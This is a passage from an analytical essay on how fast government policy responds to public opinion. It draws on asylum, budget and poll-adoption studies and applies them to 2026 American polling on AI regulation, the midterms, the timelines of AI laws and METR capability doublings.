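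|---|---|---|
| Short-term permission to stay | 260 fewer per half-year | 6 months |
| Refusals | 259 more per quarter | 9 months |
| Applications | 551 fewer per half-year | 1 year |
| Removals of failed applicants | 42 more per half-year | 18 months |

Grants of full asylum did not respond reliably. Jennings thinks this is because the Geneva Convention sets the criteria for them, while officials had more discretion over short-term permission and removals. Hartland's later data cast some doubt on this, since British grants of refugee status fell when salience rose, while lesser forms of protection showed no reliable change.

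The delays are approximate. Jennings tried lags of up to 36 months and kept whichever fitted best, which tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is. His half-yearly series also have only about twenty observations or fewer. His measure of concern doesn't show what people wanted, although other surveys leave little doubt. The share who wanted the number of immigrants "reduced a lot" rose from 39% in 1995 to 49% in 2003.

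He also tested which government actions were followed by a sudden change in the number of applications. In November 2002, the government began to require visas from Zimbabweans, and a new act made some failed applicants leave the country before they could appeal. Applications fell by about 1,240 a month. Zimbabweans had made about 640 applications a month that year, so the visa rule can't explain the whole fall. Measures around the following January, including the closure of the Sangatte refugee centre near Calais and new search equipment at the port, coincided with a further fall of about 600 a month.

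Ministers then extended the new appeal rules to more countries in April and July 2003. They used secondary legislation, which lets ministers make detailed rules under an existing act, so they didn't need to pass another act and could make the first extension within five months. Removals rose by about 150 a month after the first extension and by about 130 after the second.

Jennings found no immediate effect from the change of government in 1997, new home secretaries, performance targets or parliamentary inquiries. He also found none when the immigration directorate's budget roughly doubled two years in a row. Some of these may have worked gradually, which a test for sudden changes would miss. He started with more than 150 possible causes and about eleven years of monthly data, so a few of the effects he did find could be coincidences. But it makes sense that changing the rules officials apply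 would work faster than appointing a new minister or setting a new target.

*The vanishing asylum seeker* (Hatton, 2008) reports that asylum applications fell from 103,080 in 2002 to 27,900 in 2007, and that ministers were quick to claim the credit. They probably deserved some of it. *The Rise and Fall of Asylum* (Hatton, 2009) found that tougher policies deterred people from applying to rich countries, but that violence and terror in the countries they were fleeing explained much of the variation. Concern also tends to peak when arrivals do, and arrivals may then fall whatever the government does. Refusals and removals are therefore better evidence of a response than applications, because officials control them directly.

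The public may have responded more slowly than officials. Jennings estimated that 1,000 extra applications in a quarter raised public concern by 1.28 points, but only after 11 quarters. With another year for applications to fall in response, the full loop takes nearly four years. The 11-quarter delay could easily result from searching for the best-fitting lag, and Hartland found no direct effect of application numbers on salience between 2002 and 2019. Still, a government that can act within months may wait years for enough people to notice the problem.

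### A checklist for a new issue

These questions help to judge whether the response to a new issue is likely to be fast or slow:

1. Can officials act under powers they already have? If so, the response could take months. If the legislature has to pass a new law, several years is more likely.
2. Do many people bring the issue up without prompting, and have they done so for some time?
3. Does the issue come up for decision regularly, as a budget does, or does it have to compete for a place on the agenda?
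4. Is one government clearly responsible for it?
5. Can a coalition partner, a court or a treaty block the change people want?

Whether officials already have the power to act deserves the most weight, because public pressure can't make them use a power they don't have. Whether the issue is salient is the easiest question to get wrong, because many people who tell a pollster they support rules for AI, for example, may never have thought about it before. If a new law is necessary and the issue is not salient, it is safest to assume a long wait of unpredictable length, possibly followed by a large change within a year or two.

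## Checking whether the response is real and whose opinion counts

The lag estimates rest on the assumption that policy changed because the public wanted it to. If that is wrong, a government that seems quick to respond may not be responding at all. Other mistakes make governments look slower or less responsive than they are.

### When politicians lead the public

Suppose a president decides in January to ban a chemical, spends the year giving speeches about its dangers, and signs the ban in December. Polls show support rising from the spring. An analyst would see opinion move first and policy follow within months, although the public was following the president. A campaign group that produced the same rise in support might get no ban.

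If politicians prepare the public for what they have already decided to do, next year's change in policy should predict this year's change in opinion. Studies of spending have found little sign of this.

The other usual reply, that demand for defence falls after spending rises, is weaker than it seems. A president could persuade the public to raise its preferred level, P*, by 10 units and then raise policy by 10. Demand would rise and then fall back, just as it would if the public had led. The case that the public leads therefore has to rest mostly on evidence about timing, which comes mainly from budgets. On a new and technical subject, where few people have settled views, politicians probably have more room to shape opinion.

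An event can also move public opinion and policy at the same time, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may have done for defence. If so, the measured lag is a fair guide to how soon policy would change after a similar shock, but too short an estimate for a campaign that changes people's minds without one.

Both errors mostly exaggerate how much policy responds (β) and how soon it starts. The half-response time depends on ρ, the share of policy that carries over from year to year, which is estimated mainly from past policy. Reversed causation is therefore a good reason to distrust a first response at six months, but a weak reason to revise the half-response time of 7 to 17 years for state social policy.

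### Half of very popular proposals fail

Gilens took 1,779 poll questions about proposed changes in American federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Of the changes that fewer than one person in ten favoured, 11% happened, compared with 60% of those that at least nine in ten favoured.

People often cite Gilens's research for the claim that changes backed by 80% of the public pass about 43% of the time. The 43% is his fitted curve's prediction at exactly 80% support. Of the 240 changes that at least 80% of people favoured, the government adopted 48%, which is also slightly less than half.

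Gilens describes this as a bias towards the status quo. The average proposal had the support of just over half the public, but only a third of proposals passed. Unpopular changes sometimes pass too. The curve predicts adoption 19% of the time at 20% support and 43% at 80% support, a difference of 24 percentage points. Some popular changes would have happened whether or not the public liked them.

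These rates can be turned into rough waiting times. If a share p of proposals passes within four years, and the chance of passing is the same every year, half of them will have passed after this many years:

4 × ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p)

The table applies the formula to Gilens's predicted adoption rates.

| Type of policy | Adopted within four years at 20% support | Adopted within four years at 80% support | Implied typical wait at 80% support |
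|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy and national security | 33% | 72% | 2.2 years |
| Economic policy | 15% | 52% | 3.8 years |
| Religious and moral issues | 5% | 42% | 5.1 years |
| Social welfare | 10% | 31% | 7.5 years |
| All proposals | 19% | 43% | 4.9 years |

Any estimated wait longer than four years is an extrapolation and is probably too short, because the easier proposals pass first and the harder ones remain.

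Foreign policy changes fastest, which Gilens attributes to the president's ability to act without Congress. This fits the British asylum case, where ministers who already had the legal power to act did so within months.

Organised opposition delays policy change. About 35% of proposals passed when interest groups were absent or evenly balanced. Gilens found that groups were better at blocking changes they disliked than at securing ones they wanted. Their positions correlated at −0.72 with public support on the 55 environmental questions where they took a stand, and at −0.53 on gun control. A popular rule that an industry dislikes may therefore take longer than the table suggests. This is a concern for AI because companies in the industry spend heavily on politics.

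The ten-year half-response time for the states already includes the bias towards existing policy, which ρ measures, so adding several more years for that bias would count the same delay twice. Gilens's shorter waits don't contradict the state estimate, because they are for single proposals rather than a whole body of law.

### Whether the rich decide

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used the same poll questions to compare the influence of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and interest groups. Each predicted policy when tested alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one equation, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the one for the rich fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and several journalists went further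 and called the United States an oligarchy. If Gilens and Page are right, a poll of the whole public predicts policy only when the rich agree with the public.

Bashir (2015) argues that the equation can't reliably separate the influence of middle-income and rich people because their views are so similar. The correlation between the two groups' views was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for shared survey error. Bashir generated artificial data in which middle-income people had about half as much influence as the rich, and ran the same kind of regression on it. In more than a fifth of the trials, the regression estimated middle-income influence at roughly zero. This shows that the method could easily miss such influence, though it doesn't prove that the influence exists.

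A simpler approach is to count how often each group gets its way. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the rich had an advantage in getting new policies adopted. A change passed 37% of the time when only the rich favoured it, and 26% when only the middle did. By the formula above, the typical wait would be about six years for a change that only the rich want and nine for one that only the middle wants.

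However, counting majorities hides differences in the level of support. A proposal that 55% of the middle and 75% of the rich support counts as agreement, though a much larger share of the rich want it. Branham and colleagues found that when the groups agreed, a proposal was about 10 points more likely to pass if the rich supported it more than the middle did. When Gilens looked only at the 322 proposals on which support differed by more than 10 points, outcomes tracked the support of the rich (a coefficient of 0.47) but not that of the middle (−0.01). The rich probably have more influence, but the evidence that the middle has none is weak.

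For estimating a lag, whether groups' opinions change at the same time matters more than whether the groups want the same things. In *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, Enns and Wlezien measured policy mood separately for low-, middle- and high-income Americans from 1956 to 2006. Movement shared by all three groups accounted for 84.3% of the variation, and differences between the groups accounted for 12.3%. A researcher who used the mood of high-income Americans instead of everyone's would therefore find much the same lag.

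Averages can hide sharp disagreements about particular policies. High- and low-income people differed by an average of only five points in their net support for spending on defence, health, education, crime and the environment, but by more than thirty on welfare. If a proposal divides people by income and the rich oppose it, an estimate based on the whole public is probably too optimistic.

### Moving with opinion without matching it

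The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in the 1970s that a strong correlation between what constituents want and what legislators do doesn't show that the two are close. He recommended a regression instead, which in its simplest form is:

policy = α + β × opinion + error

Here β is the full effect of opinion, whereas in the partial-adjustment model it was the one-year effect. If policy and opinion are on the same scale, a perfect match requires a β of 1 and an α of 0. With a β of 1 and an α of −20, policy would follow every change in opinion but stay 20 units below it.

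In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each American state. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, but it matched the majority only about half the time.

One possible reason is that politicians overshoot. Suppose 51 of 100 districts want policy 10 units left of centre and 49 want it 10 units right, but each member votes 20 units to their own side. Members' votes closely follow the differences between districts, yet the chamber's majority votes 20 units left of centre when the country is almost evenly split. If two districts switch from left to right, the majority will vote 20 units right of centre.

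Something similar has happened in the US House of Representatives. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2014), in *Representation*, compared members' votes from 1875 to 2010 with the preferences of their districts, which they inferred from presidential elections. Members had become considerably more responsive to their own districts over the previous 40 years, but the House as a whole had become less representative, moving too far left under Democrats and too far right under Republicans.

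The 2006 midterm elections are harder to interpret. In a 2007 draft, *Preference Aggregation, Representation, and Elected American Political Institutions*, Bafumi and Herron reported that the elections seemed to bring Congress close to the median voter. In the published version, *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism* (2010), they concluded that the House had jumped from too conservative to too liberal. The later result should probably take precedence, and it makes the election look less like a correction than the draft did.

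In *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, Matsusaka (2024) tested whether responsiveness predicts congruence. He again compared legislators with voters on laws that went to a referendum, using 4,192 votes on 33 state laws. Legislators voted with their district's majority (congruence) 66% of the time. For each law and chamber, he then estimated how much more likely legislators were to vote for the law when more of their constituents supported it (responsiveness). Differences in responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence.

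Measured responsiveness could even be higher where legislators matched their districts less often. On laws that voters later approved, 80% of legislators' votes matched their districts, compared with 49% on laws that voters repealed, yet measured responsiveness was higher for the repealed laws.

Matsusaka also gives an example in which responding to a change in opinion moves policy further from what people want. The minimum wage is $11, and people want $10 but then come to want $11. A government that responds fully raises the wage by the same $1, to $12, while one that does nothing gives people what they want.

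His test is limited as evidence about lags because it compares districts at one moment and doesn't follow a government over time. Many of the 66 estimates are also noisy because they come from the votes of a single small chamber. But the test is a good reason not to infer from a fast response that people are getting the policy they want.

None of this changes the half-response time, but it does affect where policy stands when that time is up. If policy starts far from what people want, it can respond fully and still fall short. If parties overshoot, policy may reach the level people want sooner than expected, then go past it and swing back when the other party wins. Anyone who needs a rule to reach a certain strength and stay there has to estimate the starting gap and the risk of reversal separately.

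### Whether policy decides elections

Achen and Larry Bartels make a more basic objection in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote according to party loyalty, social identity and how the economy has done recently, and that many take their policy views from the party they already support. They also argue that voters know too little about what officials have done to hold them to account. Elections would then give politicians only a weak reason to follow public opinion, and the results would provide little evidence of which policies people want.

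Achen and Bartels's best-known example is their claim that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach communities in 1916 after a series of fatal shark attacks, which no president could have prevented. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) re-examined the claim and concluded that shark attacks don't affect presidential elections. The main argument doesn't depend on this example, because plenty of other evidence shows that people vote on things besides policy.

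Politicians behave as if voters care. Gilens found that policy followed preferences nearly twice as closely in presidential election years as in years without a federal election (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.35). When he adjusted for party control and how long the president's party had held office, the difference between presidential election years and other years was 0.43, with a standard error of 0.19. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. On proposals that divided rich and poor, the preferences of the poor had a detectable effect only in presidential election years.

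There is also some evidence that governing parties tend to lose votes in American national elections when they move policy far from the centre. The evidence from the states is weaker, as Kriner pointed out in a review. But even a small penalty may influence politicians, who can't know in advance which issue will lose them a close race.

Achen and Bartels's argument has little effect on the measured lags, which describe how policy moved after opinion did, whatever the politicians' reasons. It matters more for predicting how an election will affect policy. Unless an issue decides many votes, forecasters shouldn't assume that the next election will speed up the response.

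Policy can still change faster when the presidency changes parties. The share of proposals that passed jumped when this happened in 1981, 1993 and 2001. Policy also followed public preferences more closely in the first years of a new party's control, but on proposals that divided people by income, it moved closer mainly to what the rich wanted. A change of party is therefore a good opportunity for a proposal that is ready and that the new president likes, but it helps other popular ideas less.

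### The questions pollsters ask

Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians and journalists are already discussing. Gilens's data measure the wait for a policy change from when a pollster asks about it, which may be long after people first wanted it. If five years passed before the first poll, the typical wait of 4.9 years would be about ten. The data also omit demands that never reach the agenda, so the adoption rates probably overstate how often popular wishes in general become policy.

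Another bias works in the opposite direction, because pollsters have more chances to ask about long disputes. Suppose ten demands arise each year, and the government meets nine of them after one year and the tenth after twenty. At any moment, nine quick cases and twenty slow ones are open, so 69% of open issues are slow, although only 10% of demands are. A pollster who picked from the open issues would make the government look far less responsive than it is. This is a more general form of Caughey's point about the minimum wage.

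Referendums don't solve the problem because, as Matsusaka notes, the laws people challenge, like the subjects pollsters choose, tend to be more controversial than most. A better test would start with a list of problems drawn up before they became news, and follow each one until the government acted or the study ended. This would be difficult because pollsters seldom ask about issues that nobody is discussing.

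The two biases affect the estimates in different ways, so we can't assume they cancel out. For an issue that pollsters already ask about regularly, the published waits need little adjustment, and the true ones may be somewhat shorter. For a new issue, the time it takes to reach the agenda adds to every lag measured from a poll, and none of these studies shows how long that is.

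## Reading public demand and enacted policy on AI

AI is a new issue by the standards of these studies. It came to most people's attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are about four years of public opinion and policy to examine. That is too short a period to estimate ρ, but long enough to see what Americans are asking for, how much they care, and how soon the first binding rules followed.

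### Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has asked people more than once whether they want more or less regulation of AI. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more in October 2026 and 12% wanted less, a net support of +54. In December 2025, 60% wanted more. If the share wanting less was also 12% then, net support rose from +48. With about 1,000 people in each survey, a six-point change would be too large to explain by sampling error.

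Rasmussen Reports, whose polls tend to favor Republicans, found a similar majority with a different question. In its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of 1,074 likely voters said in September 2026 that the government needs to regulate AI, and 26% said it should stay out of the way and let the market decide. The first figure was 61% in March, but the three-point rise could easily be chance. Someone who is happy with today's rules would still say that the government needs to regulate AI, so Rasmussen's question comes closer to measuring the preferred level, P*, while Navigator's measures the relative preference, R.

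The highest figure comes from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October, in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Even if everyone else had answered "too much", net support would be +52.

In an earlier survey, from August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI or that it would go too far. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21% said too far.

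| Date | Pollster | Choice offered | For more | For less | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Pew | Government won't go far enough, or will go too far | 58% | 21% | +37 |
| December 2025 | Navigator | More or less regulation | 60% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Rasmussen | Regulate, or stay out of the way | 61% | – | – |
| September 2026 | Rasmussen | Regulate, or stay out of the way | 64% | 26% | +38 |
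| October 2026 | Navigator | More or less regulation | 66% | 12% | +54 |
| October 2026 | USC | Government does too little, or not | 76% | – | At least +52 |

Only rows from the same pollster are comparable. The gap between Pew's +37 and Navigator's +54 exists mostly because they asked different questions, so it doesn't show a 17-point rise in two years.

Pew's longer series covers a vaguer subject, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. General concern then levelled off, while demand for regulation in Navigator's polls kept rising in 2026.

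Some polls have found majority support for AI safety standards and human control of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, in a question that mentioned the standards might slow development, and 73% concern about a possible threat to human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten say the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a smaller majority, 58% of 1,000 registered voters, opposes letting companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything.

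The very high figures are less impressive than they look because few people tell pollsters they oppose safety. The 58% figure is probably a better guide to how people would react to a rule that stopped companies from doing something.

The public is also much clearer about wanting more regulation than about who should do it. Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, and a new federal agency got 33%. When the Harris Poll asked directly about a bipartisan government agency, 74% of voters favoured it, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters would accept several quite different laws.

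### How much voters care

The answer depends heavily on how many issues a pollster lets people choose.

In June 2026, only 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second, according to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In October, Navigator asked for the top five issues that the president and Congress should work on, and 21% included AI. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults that month let people name as many issues as they liked, and 35% named AI as one of the most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

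| Poll | What people chose | AI | Top economic issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | One biggest issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Five priorities | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |

In all three polls, AI ranked far behind prices. In a fourth, of 1,502 registered voters in September, it ranked last of 13 issues, though half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter AI rules, commissioned that poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). This makes the low ranking more believable, since Bores would presumably have preferred a higher one.

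However, salience is rising much faster than support. In Navigator's polls, the share of respondents who put AI among their five priorities was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. AI grew more in 2026 than any other issue Navigator tested, and had drawn level with crime and taxes.

Soroka and Wlezien's formula multiplies the public's relative preference by its salience, which gives a rough measure of the pressure on politicians. Between December and October, the share wanting more regulation rose by a tenth (from 60% to 66%) and the share making AI a priority tripled, so the product is now about 3.3 times as large. Nearly all of the new pressure therefore comes from people who already wanted regulation and have started to care about it. They may lose interest just as quickly if a recession or another war pushes AI down their list of priorities,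 as happened to other issues in Wlezien's Gallup data.

### What the November 2026 midterms showed

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, helped them win.

The exit polls support a weaker version of this. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed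 and still voted mainly for their own party. Because most voters on both sides opposed data centres, that opposition can't explain much of the difference between them. It may still have decided some close races, where a shift of a few points is enough.

Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

But opposition to data centres, which has more political force than worry about loss of control, has less to do with safety. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs, and many people connect data centres with their own power bills. Opposition rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Somebody who votes against a data centre because of the electricity price may have no opinion about testing AI models,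 and would be satisfied if the company built it in another state.

The election was also the first in which both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent large sums. The money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

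The AI super PACs' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined spending was nearly 30% of what AI super PACs spent on all 68 seats. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held much the same position. The result therefore shows little about what voters thought of AI rules, though the industry's network could say it had beaten an author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

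In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, as one would expect in a good year for Democrats, regardless of voters' views on AI.

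Some news coverage makes the industry's defeat sound larger than it was by adding AI money to cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races with a result. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto. White also points out that a group can buy an excellent win rate by giving to candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future spent most of its $10 million in the general election on such seats, so its record of wins is as poor a measure of its influence as the combined record of losses.

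Whether politicians have learned from this matters more for policy, and there are signs that they are anticipating voters' reactions. In OPB's *Data center backlash*, reporter Clara Ence Morse describes politicians proposing new rules for data centres, and in some cases complete moratoriums, as voters turned against the centres. Politicians also have less reason than before to fear the industry's money. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs changed tactics before election day because of a backlash in both parties.

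Selection will take longer. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but President Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The dates of the main laws

The European Union was the first large jurisdiction to pass a general law on AI. Its AI Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

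California's SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The table gives the month when each law reached each stage.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Binding | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
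| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 for most, later postponed | With the postponed dates |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
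| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 for platforms | May 2026 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Not enacted | – | – |

The last column gives the date from which officials can impose penalties. A first fine could come much later.

Two of the laws were delayed after legislators had passed them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay of 16 months for most high-risk systems, to December 2027, and of a year for those built into products such as machinery, to August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments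 that brought it closer to California's law, and the start moved to January 2027, about nine months later than under the original version.

California's law also followed a failed attempt. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect, and it succeeded partly because the second bill required less.

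In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Mousicos wrote on October 30, 2026 that the country had passed no federal AI laws. This is true of laws on developing advanced models, but the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. A bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release.

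In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. It could have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the Senate's choice to leave the states alone was one of the more important federal decisions on AI.

### From majority support to a binding rule

Measuring how long policy takes to respond requires a date when the public first wanted AI regulated. A reasonable early date is January 2023, when 55% of Americans told Monmouth University pollsters they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Pew's August 2024 survey gives a stricter date, because its question offered a choice between too much regulation and too little.

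| Rule | Time since January 2023 | Time since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| New York RAISE Act | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| Federal rule on advanced models | None after 3.9 years | None after 2.3 years |

A binding law in under three years is quick compared with state social policy, where half of the response to public opinion takes about ten years. But California and New York were the first of fifty states to pass laws of this kind, so their times understate how long states typically take. The times are also measured from national opinion to state law. Californians may have wanted regulation earlier than other Americans did, in which case they waited longer than the table shows.

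The federal delay in regulating AI isn't unusual so far. By Gilens's adoption rates, even proposals with 80% support typically took four or five years to be adopted. More AI regulation has less support than that, and a well-funded industry opposes much of it.

Europe's interval is harder to measure. In a Eurobarometer survey from March 2017, 88% of Europeans agreed that robots and AI require careful management. The rules for general-purpose models began to bind 8.4 years later. But few people would object to careful management of any technology, so 2017 is probably too early a starting point. Measured from the Commission's proposal, the rules became binding after 4.3 years, and the Commission could enforce them after 5.3. This still overstates how long the response to ChatGPT took, because the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during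 the negotiations.

The implementation lag varied widely. SB 53 became binding three months after enactment, and the RAISE Act will take about a year. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took 14 months to become binding and 26 to become enforceable, and most of its high-risk rules will take 42 months. The EU required much more than California did, so it had more to prepare, and companies had more reason to seek delay.

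Policy responded fastest to public opinion on data centres. Opposition passed 50% in the first half of 2026, and by November voters were rejecting data centres at the ballot box. Voters didn't have to wait for a legislature, and a local vote against a building is simpler than a law on how to test an AI model.

None of these intervals shows that people got what they asked for. Policy has responded to opinion but is not yet congruent with it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to write and publish their own safety plans. In contrast, 86% of Americans said they supported making companies meet a standard written by someone else, which neither law does. There is also no binding American rule that limits the development of smarter-than-human AI.

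### Whether AI is a partisan issue

Coggins and colleagues sorted issues into partisan, nonpartisan and cultural-shift categories, and AI currently looks mostly nonpartisan. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. The USC survey found a wider gap between the parties, 86% to 68%, but still a large majority in each. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI. The Senate's 99–1 vote fits this pattern, as does the fact that both AI networks run one super PAC for each party.

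The parties may be starting to divide over AI. Rasmussen found that voters preferred Democrats on AI by a significant margin, and Democrats gained from the opposition to data centres. Democratic governors signed both state laws. However, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people had little confidence in either party to manage AI. If Democrats decide that the issue wins votes and Republicans respond by defending the industry, AI could become an ordinary partisan issue within an election or two.

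Support for regulation would then probably fall once a Democrat was in the White House, whether or not that president had done anything about AI. The rise from 60% to 66% under a Republican president fits the partisan pattern too, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Breaking down Navigator's numbers by party would help, because a partisan reaction should come mainly from Democrats and independents.

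It is too early to call AI a cultural-shift issue. The record covers about four years, in which general concern jumped once and then stayed flat for two years.

### No sign yet that rules reduce demand

Public demand for AI rules rose between Navigator's two polls, even though SB 53 became binding between them, in January 2026. If the public were reacting thermostatically to policy, demand should have fallen a little after the first rules took effect. Since ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP, a rise in demand (R) after a rise in policy (P) means that the public's preferred level of policy (P*) rose by more than policy did. This isn't surprising, because AI systems became much more capable during the year and news of their misbehaviour reached many more people.

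The USC survey reports results by region, which allows a second rough check. The share who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI was 80% in the West, 77% in the Northeast, 75% in the Midwest and 73% in the South. California is by far the most populous state in the West and was the only state with a law like SB 53 in force. If the law had satisfied people, the share should have been lowest in the West.

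This is weak evidence against feedback. Many people take "the government" to mean the federal government, the West includes a dozen other states, and the regional differences are small. SB 53 is also a modest law that most Californians have probably never heard of. A much better test would be to tell half the Californians in a survey about SB 53, then ask all of them whether they want more regulation.

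Thermostatic feedback will probably appear first over data centres, where people can easily see what has changed. If opposition falls in places that have blocked data centres but stays high elsewhere, the public is responding to policy. Much of the anger now pushing politicians to act on AI could then disappear even if no one has written a rule about AI models.

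## Comparing the political lag with the speed of AI development

California took about three years to turn majority support for AI regulation into a binding law. Whether that is quick enough depends on how far AI advances in three years and how soon people could lose the ability to correct it. Researchers can measure the pace of AI progress fairly well, but they can only guess when people might lose that ability.

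### Six or seven doublings in a congressional term

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress with the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

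In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, time horizons would double about 6.7 times during a two-year term in the US House of Representatives. That is about a hundredfold increase, from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, or some sixteen months of full-time work.

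| Political interval | Length | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from enactment until it was binding | 3 months | 0.8 |
| From a spring poll to the US budget | 6 months | 1.7 |
| One term in the House | 2 years | 6.7 |
| Typical wait for a federal proposal with 80% support | 4.9 years | 16 |
| Half response of social policy in the American states | 10.3 years | 34 |

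The last two rows aren't predictions. After sixteen doublings, the tasks would take one person nearly 900 years of full-time work, and nobody knows how to test an AI model on tasks that long.

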